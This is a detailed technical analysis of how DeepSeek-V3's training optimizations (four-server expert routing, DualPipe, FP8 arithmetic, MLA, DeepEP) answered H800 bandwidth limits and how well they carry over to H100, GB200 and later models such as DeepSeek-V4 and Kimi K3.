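The saving can be calculated from the sizes DeepSeek published. Dispatch uses one byte per number and combine uses two, so each server visited adds 7,168 bytes on the way out and 14,336 on the way back. The table gives the InfiniBand traffic for one token in one layer, ignoring small extras. It includes the token's own server as a destination, as Zhao and colleagues do.

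| | Eight servers | Four servers |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | 57,344 bytes | 28,672 bytes |
| Combine | 114,688 bytes | 57,344 bytes |
| Total | 172,032 bytes | 86,016 bytes |
| Time at 50 GB/s (rated speed) | 3.4 microseconds | 1.7 microseconds |
| Time at 40 GB/s (practical speed) | 4.3 microseconds | 2.2 microseconds |

A training step covered about 63 million tokens and took 19.9 seconds. Over 58 layers and both the forward and backward passes, sending each token to eight servers would keep each InfiniBand card busy for about 15 seconds of every step at the practical speed, while sending it to four takes about 8 seconds. These are minimum times that assume perfectly even traffic, which may be why they are below DeepSeek's one-to-one estimate.

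Eight servers is the worst case, though. If the router picked eight experts at random, they would occupy 5.3 servers on average, so the limit alone would cut InfiniBand traffic by roughly a quarter to a third. Forwarding over NVLink would account for the rest of the saving.

Forwarding puts more load on NVLink, which is slower in the export version of the chip, but NVLink could handle it. Sending eight copies out and eight results back over NVLink takes at most 1.1 microseconds at 160 GB/s, while the InfiniBand transfer takes 1.7 microseconds even at its rated speed. The two transfers run at the same time, so InfiniBand determines the total time. DeepSeek calculated that a token could use up to 13 experts in four servers with the same communication time.

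Restoring the H100's NVLink speed would have shortened the NVLink part to about half a microsecond but left the InfiniBand part unchanged, so this bottleneck would have remained. A larger gap between the two links gives engineers more reason to keep each token within a few servers, so the best limit for an H100 cluster might be even stricter.

The limit prevents the router from using an expert in a fifth server, even if that expert is well suited to the token. DeepSeek had used a similar restriction in V2, limiting the number of chips per token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). It dropped the server limit in its next major model, V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company redesigned how it split work among chips to keep training efficient without the limit. DeepSeek had used the limit to save bandwidth, not because it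 improved the model.

### Communicating while computing

DeepSeek overlapped most of the remaining communication with computation, using a schedule called DualPipe. It had split the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages on different chips, which is called pipeline parallelism. Small batches of text pass forward through the stages to produce predictions, then backward to produce gradients.

DualPipe pairs one batch's forward pass with another's backward pass. It splits each batch's work on a stage into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine. While one batch's data is in transit, the chip computes on the other. Batches enter the pipeline from both ends, so the chips have a steady supply of these pairs. This requires each chip to store two sets of parameters, but the extra memory is modest because the experts are spread over many chips.

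A pipeline also leaves chips idle while they wait for the first batches to arrive and the last ones to finish. Suppose that one stage takes one unit of time going forward and two going backward, half of that for the gradients of the weights, and that communication is free. The formulas in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* then give each chip 45 idle units per training step under a common older schedule, 15 under ZB1P, a newer one, and 14 under DualPipe. Because DualPipe barely improves on ZB1P here, its main benefit in a run like V3's is overlapping communication with computation. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2.1 seconds of this idle time remaining in each 19.9-second step.

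DualPipe could save many chip-hours by reducing the time chips spend waiting, although it doesn't reduce operations or traffic. With communication and computation taking equal time, a run with no overlap between them would need nearly twice as many hours.

Moving the data also uses processing capacity on the chip. An H800 has 132 processor blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them for communication. Those 20 pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink, add up results from the experts, and convert numbers between formats. DeepSeek tuned the communication code with customized instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, so that it would interfere less with computation on the other 112 blocks.

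Reserving 20 of the chip's processor blocks for communication leaves 15 percent fewer for the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek accepted this because 20 blocks were enough to use both links at full speed, and it would have lost more computing time if chips had to wait for data. It called the arrangement inefficient and asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication.

### Saving memory to avoid tensor parallelism

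Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient with limited NVLink bandwidth. In this way of dividing a model, several chips share each large matrix multiplication and combine their partial results in every layer. The chips exchange so much data that engineers usually keep them inside one server. DeepSeek still used tensor parallelism when running the finished model.

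Tensor parallelism also saves memory, since each chip stores only a slice of each matrix and some of the intermediate results. DeepSeek trained without it, so it had to save memory in other ways. It discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass, which takes some extra arithmetic. It stored other intermediate results, and part of the optimizer's data, in smaller number formats. It also kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory instead of on the chips.

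### Eight-bit arithmetic

Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles their speed on an H800 without changing the number of operations. FP8 also halved the bytes sent in the dispatch step. DeepSeek kept the combine step at 16 bits, so total traffic between experts fell by only a quarter.

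An 8-bit format can represent only a narrow range of values. If engineers scale a whole matrix to fit its largest number, the small ones lose most of their precision. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 numbers in a token's data and for every 128 by 128 block of weights, so an unusually large value affects only the numbers that share its scale. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in higher precision.

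Another problem was that the H800's arithmetic units keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add up long series of FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 percent. DeepSeek solved this by moving the total to more precise registers after every 128 products. The problem gets worse in wider models because they need longer sums, so a test on a narrow model could miss it.

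DeepSeek compared FP8 with 16-bit training on two models, one with about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with about 230 billion parameters trained on 0.9 trillion. In both cases, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training, a difference DeepSeek considered to be within normal random variation.

A difference of that size could still matter in terms of compute. If the loss is 2.0, of which 0.4 is reducible, and the scaling exponent is 0.1, a loss 0.25 percent higher is equivalent to losing about 12 percent of the training compute. That figure is the upper limit from the test under those assumptions, not a measured penalty, and it is small compared with a possible doubling of speed.

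### Compressed attention memory

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with V2, mainly saves memory when the finished model generates text. Like multi-query attention, it shrinks the data stored about earlier tokens. It keeps one compressed list of numbers per token and reconstructs what each attention head needs from that list. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, at two bytes each, or about 70 kilobytes per token. Zhao and colleagues give 516 kilobytes per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model whose attention heads already share their stored data in groups.

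For a text of 131,072 tokens, V3's key-value cache takes up about 9 gigabytes and Llama's takes up 68. Generating each new token requires reading the whole cache, so a smaller one saves memory bandwidth as well as space. The H800 has the same memory bandwidth as the H100, so MLA cannot be a response to the export cut. MLA also explains little of V3's low training cost, because training does not need a growing cache.

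### What the 2.788 million hours cover

The main training run took 2.664 million H800-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on later training. The total of 2.788 million excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design, methods and data.

Zhao and colleagues put the training compute for V3's main run at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing that total by the run's chip-hours gives about 385 trillion operations per second for each chip. This matches the speed they measured, which is 39 percent of the H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Since V3 did most of its multiplications in FP8, for which the peak is twice as high, the chips ran at closer to a fifth of their theoretical peak.

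Most of the saving in operations came from the mixture of experts. Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3. The two models also differ in data, training length and performance, so this ratio is not V3's compute-equivalent gain.

The excluded experiments used a non-negligible amount of compute. Comparing one method once took two runs of the 230-billion-parameter test model. If that model needed about as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V2, each run used roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 percent of V3's main run. Zhao and colleagues describe a general procedure of testing each technique extensively on small models, doing a little tuning at large scale, and then combining everything in a single full run.

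Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total hardware are much larger than 2,048 chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* mentions a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s, which conflicts with SemiAnalysis' H800 count. It also argues that DeepSeek probably needed a lot of compute to learn how to use less. The size of the FP8 tests makes this plausible, but DeepSeek has not published the total compute used in its experiments.

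### Whether the design makes sense only on an H800

Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimizations. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips, which Thompson mistakenly described as a lack of memory bandwidth.

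| Measure | What it saves | Whether the cap explains it |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | NVLink bandwidth | Yes, by DeepSeek's own account |
| Recalculating and shrinking stored data | Chip memory | Partly, since it made up for the lack of tensor parallelism |
| Four-server limit | InfiniBand bandwidth | No, useful for any large MoE run with much slower links between servers |
| DualPipe | Waiting time | No, useful for any large MoE run with heavy traffic |
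| 20 blocks for communication | Waiting time, at the expense of arithmetic | Mostly no, since InfiniBand traffic needs handling on an H100 too |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Chip time, memory and traffic | No, useful on any chip that supports it |
| MLA | Memory and memory bandwidth in use | No, useful on any chip |
| Mixture of experts | Operations | No, useful on any chip |

Taken literally, Thompson's claim holds for only one major decision, avoiding tensor parallelism, and for some of the memory savings that followed from it. The mixture of experts is the only measure in the table that mainly reduces the number of operations, and it would do so on any chip. Most of the others deal with InfiniBand traffic or the speed of arithmetic, and the export version of the chip changed neither.

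Engineers working with unrestricted chips have made many of the same choices. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, gives a configuration for training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s. The configuration uses 8-bit arithmetic, overlaps communication with computation, and moves tokens between experts with DeepEP, the communication software that DeepSeek released. It also adds two-way tensor parallelism outside the experts, as one would expect when NVLink runs at full speed. But the paper's configuration for the newer GB200, which has even faster links, uses no tensor parallelism, so avoiding it can make sense even without a bandwidth cap.

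These engineers took V3's architecture as given, so their choices show that the optimizations are useful for training such a model on H100s, but not that a laboratory with plenty of H100s would have designed the same model. Zhao and colleagues provide some support for Thompson's prediction about a larger cluster. They write that DeepSeek's network could have connected up to 16,384 chips, and that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. The restrictions may have affected the number of chips in the cluster more than the design of the training run.

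Thompson also makes a more modest and more convincing argument in his article. He thought that American laboratories had spent little time on such optimizations because buying better Nvidia hardware was easier. A shortage could explain why DeepSeek put so much work into methods that would help on almost any cluster. Thompson wrote that the methods would extend to Huawei's chips and that DeepSeek would be even more effective with more compute.

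## What those optimizations are worth on full-specification clusters

Most of DeepSeek's measures for the H800 shortened the time that chips spend waiting for data. Such a measure helps only if there is waiting left to remove, so its value depends on the hardware and on the other measures in use.

### Hiding communication behind computation

Let t_p be the time a chip spends computing in one training step, and t_c the time it spends exchanging data. If the chip does one and then the other, the step takes t_c + t_p. If the two overlap fully, the step takes

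max(t_c, t_p)

Once t_c is below t_p, reducing it further gains nothing.

V3's training run gives rough values for t_p and t_c. In Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of its 19.9-second step, the chips spent about 17.5 seconds on forward and backward passes, 2.1 seconds idle in the pipeline, and 0.3 seconds on the optimizer. The 17.5 seconds slightly overestimates t_p, because some communication probably did not overlap with computation. The traffic figures in the previous section imply that the exchange between experts takes at least 7.7 seconds on InfiniBand and 3.8 seconds on NVLink. The two kinds of link work at the same time, so t_c is the larger figure, at least 7.7 seconds.

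The table leaves out the idle time and the optimizer. It assumes that an H100 achieves the same share of its rated NVLink speed as an H800.

| Chips and routing | InfiniBand time | NVLink time | Step without overlap | Step with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, at most four servers per token | 7.7 s | 3.8 s | 25.2 s | 17.5 s |
| H800, experts picked at random | 10.1 s | 3.8 s | 27.6 s | 17.5 s |
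| H800, eight servers per token | 15.3 s | 3.8 s | 32.8 s | 17.5 s |
| H100, at most four servers per token | 7.7 s | 1.7 s | 25.2 s | 17.5 s |
| H100, eight servers per token | 15.3 s | 1.7 s | 32.8 s | 17.5 s |

With InfiniBand still the bottleneck, the H100's faster NVLink changes neither step time. With full overlap, even the four-server limit saves no time.

Real exchanges take longer than these minimums, though, and overlap is never perfect, so the limit probably saved some time. Nvidia's engineers measured the exchange for V3 on H100s in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. With standard software it took 40 to 60 percent of training time, in line with DeepSeek's estimate that communication would take about as long as computation. With DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, it took 30 to 40 percent. The estimate of 31 percent without overlap in the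 first row of the table is therefore reasonable for well-optimized software.

### An H100 cluster with the same network cards

Nvidia's engineers then added a schedule similar to DeepSeek's DualPipe, which cut exposed communication from 30–40 percent of step time to under 5 percent. If computation took as long as before, each step became roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Overlapping communication with computation therefore helps about as much on H100s as on H800s. It requires extra memory for buffers, which was available only because 8-bit training had freed some.

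The H100's faster NVLink has no visible effect on overall speed. Nvidia's configuration on 1,024 H100s processed 1,412 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's run processed 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s, or about 1,540 per second per chip. The bandwidth-capped H800s were about 9 percent faster, even though Nvidia's test forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which avoids some delays. The two teams used different software and settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the links. But these numbers give little evidence that the cap slowed DeepSeek much once it had adapted.

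Gains from reduced waiting also do not multiply. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds of computation followed by 10 seconds of communication. Halving the traffic shortens the step from 20 seconds to 15, a gain of 1.33x. Overlapping the two instead shortens it to 10 seconds, a gain of 2x. With both changes, the step still takes 10 seconds, so the combined gain is 2x, even though the separate gains multiply to 2.67x.

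V3's chips ran at 39 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, so perfect utilization would give at most another 2.6x, or about 5x measured against the 8-bit peak. No real training run gets close to perfect utilization. A laboratory that keeps its utilization at 39 percent on ten times as many chips gets ten times the computation. But its utilization gives it no advantage over a rival that runs its own chips equally well, and Nvidia's free software reaches nearly the same speed.

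### Rack-scale systems

In most clusters, NVLink connects only the eight chips in a server. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 uses it to connect all 72 chips in a rack. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, 18 times the rated speed of each InfiniBand card in DeepSeek's cluster. The 64 chips that share V3's experts fit into one rack, so they can exchange data without using InfiniBand, and the four-server limit would save no InfiniBand bandwidth.

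Nvidia's engineers timed the exchange across 64 chips for a model with the same width and number of experts as V3. They compared standard software with HybridEP, a library Nvidia developed on the same principle as DeepEP.

| Chips | Standard software | HybridEP | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17.9 ms | 9.0 ms | 8.9 ms |
| GB200 | 1.8 ms | 1.4 ms | 0.3 ms |

The better software saved about 26 times as much time on the H100s as on the GB200s. For V3 on GB200s, the exchange took around 20 percent of training time before any optimization. Hiding all of it behind computation would make training at most 1.25 times as fast. Nvidia's engineers left this overlap off in their final GB200 configuration.

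The GPUs had become so fast that the servers' CPUs couldn't issue instructions quickly enough to keep them busy. The engineers reduced this delay with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a sequence of operations and replays it with a single command. DeepSeek's experience with slow links is of little help with this problem.

A GB200 chip also has more memory than an H100, 192 gigabytes compared with 80, so the engineers could store more intermediate results. They had to recalculate the results of only one part of the model, compared with four on the H100. The extra memory also let them do without tensor parallelism, which they had used on the H100s to save space. DeepSeek had avoided tensor parallelism too, but because its NVLink was slow.

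Eight-bit arithmetic still improves throughput on rack-scale systems. The GB200s processed 4,020 tokens per second per chip with 8-bit arithmetic and 3,298 with a 16-bit format, a gain of 22 percent. Across different hardware, Nvidia's engineers put the gain from 8-bit training at 10 to 25 percent, well short of the doubling that the arithmetic units offer in theory. The GB200's 8-bit throughput was 2.8 times the H100's figure. Its rated arithmetic speed is roughly 2.5 times the H100's, so faster arithmetic could account for most of the difference.

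Faster links matter more when people use a finished model and want quick answers. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the GB200 NVL72 rack with servers that hold eight B200s, chips of the same generation. When each user received 125 tokens per second, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as much text per chip. Zhao and colleagues had calculated an upper limit of 67 tokens per second for a single user over InfiniBand and about 1,200 over the rack's links, though they described the second figure as purely theoretical. DeepSeek's software could use almost all of an InfiniBand card's bandwidth, but software cannot make up for links that are eighteen times slower.

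### A cluster many times larger

Adding servers does not by itself make the exchange between experts harder. The extra chips normally train more copies of the model on different text, and each group of 64 chips still sends the same amount of data per token. If engineers spread the experts over more chips, more of the data has to leave the server, but the total volume hardly rises because at 64 chips about 98 percent of the data already has to leave the chip that holds it.

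Pipeline idle time can take up a larger share of each training step on a larger cluster. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on four times as many chips with the same amount of text per step, each pipeline would have had a quarter of the work, or about 4.4 seconds, while idle time would have stayed at roughly 2.1 seconds. The idle share of the step would have risen from about 10 percent to about 30 percent. A schedule that reduces idle time is therefore more useful on a larger cluster, unless the developer also increases the amount of text per step. Developers can't do that indefinitely, because training with very large batches uses the text less efficiently.

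DeepSeek's network design also remains useful on larger clusters, up to 16,384 chips. Each server's eight network cards connect to eight separate networks, so two layers of switches can serve that many chips. A cluster of 100,000 would need a third layer or a different design. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network costs about $4,400 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer design. In a test, V3 trained at almost the same speed on the new network as on a conventional one, at 272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens a day.

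### Costs that can outlast the shortage

Some of DeepSeek's measures have drawbacks that a laboratory would have no reason to accept on better hardware. The four-server limit rules out about 83 percent of the combinations of eight experts. Training can place experts that work well together in the same server, so the share of useful combinations lost may be smaller. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek tested the effect on accuracy, but they give no figure.

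Moonshot did without such a limit in Kimi K2. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese-language commentary, reproduces a table comparing K2 with V3. Both models use eight experts per token, but K2 has 384 experts to V3's 256 and has no expert grouping, which V3's limit depends on. According to InfoQ (2025), Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, so it managed without the limit on the same bandwidth-capped chip that DeepSeek used. DeepSeek itself dropped the limit in V4.

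Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, has explained K2's configuration from the perspective of running the finished model, so training bandwidth was not the only consideration in its design. Engineers can also limit traffic by placing all of a layer's experts in two servers, so that no token goes to more than two, whatever the router chooses. Each chip then needs more memory because it holds more experts. If communication already takes less time than the computation it overlaps with, extra traffic adds no delay until communication takes longer than that computation.

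DeepSeek reserved some of each chip's processor blocks for communication, which measurably slows computation. Nvidia's engineers found that giving up 20 of an H100's blocks made matrix multiplication roughly 20 percent less efficient. Matrix multiplication takes less than half of V3's training time, so each training step slows by about a tenth.

Better software has since removed most of that overhead. By its second version, *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had reduced the number of blocks needed to train a model like V3 from 24 to between 4 and 6, with equal or better performance. This improvement does not require a better chip, so a laboratory with H800s benefits as much as one with H100s.

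### DeepEP on other chips

DeepSeek built the first version of DeepEP around the H800 and V3's routing limit. Its documentation lists about 50 gigabytes per second for the exchange across 64 H800s, close to the rated speed of their network cards. Tencent engineers later made it up to 30 percent faster.

The first version of *DeepEP* also used a memory instruction in a way that Nvidia does not guarantee will work. DeepSeek found it reliable on the Hopper family, which includes the H800, H100 and H200, and provided a setting to turn it off on other chips. The default settings suited DeepSeek's cluster, and DeepSeek advised other users in the documentation to tune the library for theirs. The second version calculates the settings automatically.

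The H800, H100 and H200 belong to one family, so moving from the H800 to either of the others takes little new code. Nvidia's engineers used DeepEP for their H100 benchmark. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes using DeepEP to run K2 on 128 H200s. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, also adopted DeepEP's code. In their account of large-scale serving, vLLM's developers reported generating 2,200 tokens per second per H200.

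Blackwell, the family that includes the B200 and GB200, required more work. According to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), engineers rewrote DeepSeek's 8-bit matrix code for the new chips and used a Blackwell version of DeepEP. Blackwell hardware handles separate scales for small groups of numbers, which DeepSeek had to do in software on the H800. NVIDIA's *Scaling Expert Parallelism in TensorRT-LLM* credits DeepSeek for sharing DeepEP and its design considerations, and describes new communication code for the rack's links.

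DeepEP's speed depends mostly on the links it runs over. In tests of the second version on 16 chips with the same network cards, both Hopper and Blackwell chips sent tokens to experts at 90 gigabytes per second, a figure that includes some data that never left the chip. Inside a single server, where chips communicate only over NVLink, the first version reached 153 gigabytes per second on H800s and the second reached 726 on Blackwell chips. Reaching 726 took 64 processor blocks, and even the setting that used the fewest blocks took 24. Communication over very fast links can therefore occupy more processor blocks, even though it takes less time.

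The table gives published speeds for DeepSeek's models, in tokens per second per chip. The H100 figures for LMSYS are calculated from the speedups it reported.

| Task and developer | Earlier chip | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3, Nvidia | 1,412 (H100) | 4,020 |
| Reading a prompt, LMSYS, 8-bit experts | About 6,900 (H100) | 18,471 |
| Reading a prompt, LMSYS, 4-bit experts | About 6,900 (H100) | 26,156 |
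| Generating text, LMSYS, 8-bit experts | About 2,800 (H100) | 9,087 |
| Generating text, LMSYS, 4-bit experts | About 2,800 (H100) | 13,386 |
| Generating text, vLLM | 2,200 (H200) | 10,100 |

LMSYS advertised speedups of 3.8x for reading prompts and 4.8x for generating text, but part of each came from using 4-bit numbers, which the H100 setup did not use. With 8-bit experts, the speedups were about 2.7x and 3.3x. The vLLM figures come from different tests, so their ratio of 4.6 is only a rough estimate of the speedup. These comparisons don't separate the effect of DeepSeek's methods from that of the chips, but they show that models designed around the H800 run well on much better hardware.

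The methods have also spread beyond Nvidia. *UCCL-EP* (Xu 2026) describes a portable library that can replace DeepEP without changes to the programs that use it. It sped up training on 128 AMD chips by up to 45 percent compared with AMD's standard communication software, and inference on 32 H200s by up to 40 percent compared with Nvidia's. Both figures are maximums, so typical gains are probably smaller.

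### Chips with other weaknesses

By the same rule, overlap would save much less on an H20, the export chip with weak arithmetic and full-speed NVLink. If all of V3's computation slowed by a factor of 6.7, t_p would rise from 17.5 seconds to about 117. If only matrix multiplication slowed by that much, and it took up half of the original 17.5 seconds, t_p would be about 67 seconds. Communication would still take 7.7 seconds with the same network cards as DeepSeek's cluster, so overlap would save only 6 to 10 percent of the step, compared with 31 percent on an H800.

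A lab training on H20s therefore has little reason to work on communication and a strong reason to reduce the number of operations. Those reductions carry over to better chips, subject to the changes with scale described in earlier sections. Other choices do not carry over, such as storing intermediate results instead of recalculating them, which makes sense on an H20 because arithmetic is scarce. MLA is probably less useful on an H20 too, since it uses extra arithmetic to save memory bandwidth, which the H20 has plenty of.

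If this laboratory moved to H100s and kept its software, computation would speed up and hide less of the communication time. The share of each training step spent waiting would rise from 6–10 percent to about 31 percent. The laboratory would then need the methods that DeepSeek developed for the H800, but it could now download most of them.

Huawei's Ascend chips have their own instructions, programming tools and chip-to-chip links, so software written for them does not run on Nvidia chips, nor does DeepSeek's PTX code run on Ascend. A laboratory that moved from Ascend to Nvidia chips would have to replace most of its low-level code for arithmetic and communication, then decide again how to divide the model among chips. It could keep the model's architecture, the training data and any method that reduces the number of operations. It could also avoid much of the rewriting by using Nvidia's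 and DeepSeek's public software, so the move would probably mainly require engineers' time to adapt and test that software.

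## What happened when constrained labs' recipes were trained with more compute

DeepSeek and Moonshot have each trained a successor to a well-known model using several times as much compute. These runs are imperfect natural experiments in how a whole recipe (the architecture, optimizer, data and training procedure) performs with more compute, because both companies also changed much of the recipe.

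The compute estimates in the table assume six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, this gives slightly less than DeepSeek's own count of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
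| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | Not given at launch | 1 to 2 × 10²⁵, if it used 15.5 to 33 trillion tokens |

V4-Pro used only about three times as much compute as V3. If the gain from a mixture of experts grows by 15 to 25 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, it would grow by 7 to 11 percent over that threefold increase. Even a gain that halved with every tenfold increase would keep about 72 percent of its value. The larger runs can therefore expose methods that stop working at larger scale, but they are a poor way to detect a gain that changes slowly.

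### DeepSeek-V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V4 484 days after V3, according to BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long*. DeepSeek kept V3's small experts and most of its method for spreading tokens evenly among them, and still trained the model to predict more than one token ahead. It replaced the attention mechanism and adopted the Muon optimizer for most parameters. It more than doubled the amount of training text, adding more long documents and examples of multi-step tasks.

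DeepSeek also changed the residual connections, through which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes up through the model. Hyper-connections widen this path and let the model learn how to mix its parts. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company solved this by making the mixing weights non-negative and having every row and column add up to 1, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal.

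DeepSeek also saw sudden jumps in the loss during the main runs, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The jumps coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. DeepSeek found two remedies: capping the values inside the experts, and choosing experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. The second made training about 20 percent slower while it was active, so DeepSeek used it only after a jump. DeepSeek acknowledged that it did not fully understand why either remedy worked.

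DeepSeek V4 did not need MuonClip, which Moonshot had added for K2 to fix excessive attention scores. jianyuh (2026) explains in *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* that V4 already rescales the inputs to those scores. A problem that appears at scale in one design may therefore not appear in another.

DeepSeek compared the V4 models with V3.2, a later version of V3 that is the same size, before any of them had been post-trained. The table shows some of the scores.

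| Benchmark | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| LongBench-V2 (long texts) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

V4-Flash did better than V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks and worse on six, despite using about a quarter less compute than V3's original training run. If those results mean it performs at least as well overall, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of at least 1.3x at this scale. Some of that gain may come from better data. V4-Pro beat V3.2 on 21 benchmarks, but both V4 models did worse on BigCodeBench. V4-Pro improved most on factual knowledge, where having more parameters to store facts probably helped.

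DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro with nearly the same recipe and data, which makes them the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. V4-Pro used about four times as much compute and was better on most benchmarks, so the recipe still works at that scale. But the comparison includes no model with V3's design and V4-Pro's compute budget, so it does not show whether the 1.3x gain held, grew or shrank.

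### Kimi K2 to K3

Moonshot trained K2 on H800s in 2025, and InfoQ reports that the run had no loss spikes. K3 followed in July 2026 with 3.2 times as many active parameters. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), does not give the number of training tokens, the training compute or the type of chip. If K3 was trained on between 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, and 33 trillion, as V4-Pro was, its training compute was roughly three to seven times K2's.

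Moonshot claims that K3's recipe is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's at turning compute into capability. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report, this figure comes from scaling curves. It covers architecture, training methods and data together, and because it is a single multiple, it does not show whether the gain grows with compute. The two models came out a year apart, and 2.5x a year is slightly below the roughly 3x a year that Epoch AI estimated for language models up to 2023.

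Greater sparsity, which Moonshot lists among the reasons for the gain, probably contributed little. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token (1.8 percent), and K2 already used only 8 of 384 (2.1 percent). K3 also activates a slightly larger share of its total parameters than K2 did.

K3's attention is a better test of whether a method still works at much larger scale. Moonshot had tried its hybrid of linear and full attention in Kimi Linear, whose main test used about 3 × 10²² FLOP. K3 uses the same ratio of three linear layers to one full layer in a run at least 300 times larger. MiniMax had dropped a different hybrid because large models reasoned less well with it. K3's strong results show that such a weakness is not inevitable, but only a comparison with a version of K3 that used full attention throughout could show how much, if at all, the hybrid reduces performance.

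Moonshot did have to modify the linear layers. Some intermediate numbers in Kimi Linear could grow too large for a 16-bit format, so part of the calculation could not use the chip's fast matrix units. Diogenes explains in *Kimi K3* that Moonshot kept the numbers within range by limiting how quickly the layers can forget earlier text. The change improves utilization but does not reduce the number of operations.

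Several of K3's other features address the cost of moving data:

- K3 halves the length of each token's list of numbers, from 7,168 to 3,584, before sending it to the experts. Sending a token to 16 experts therefore takes no more traffic than sending the full list to eight.
- Each layer can draw on the outputs of earlier layers, not just the one before it. Doing this for all 93 layers separately would have taken too much memory and communication, so Moonshot grouped them into blocks. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) describes this as a compromise with the hardware.
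- Popular experts can hold up the rest of the cluster. Moonshot developed a faster way to adjust the router and reserved space for copies of busy experts, so that each chip gets the same amount of work.

Moonshot, like DeepSeek, limited the values inside the experts to keep training stable. DeepSeek capped two intermediate values at 10 before multiplying them, and Moonshot used a smooth function with a maximum of 100, so the result cannot exceed 100 in size in either model. Two teams with different designs arrived at nearly the same fix, which suggests that large mixtures of experts tend to have this problem.

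K3 also uses methods from DeepSeek. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, traces K3's compressed attention memory to DeepSeek-V2 and its approach to balancing experts to DeepSeek-V3. With another company's adaptations, these methods now work in a model with nearly three times as many active parameters as V3.

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3 percent. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capability index put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That score is consistent with Moonshot's methods helping about as much as usual, but it cannot separate their effect from that of the extra compute.

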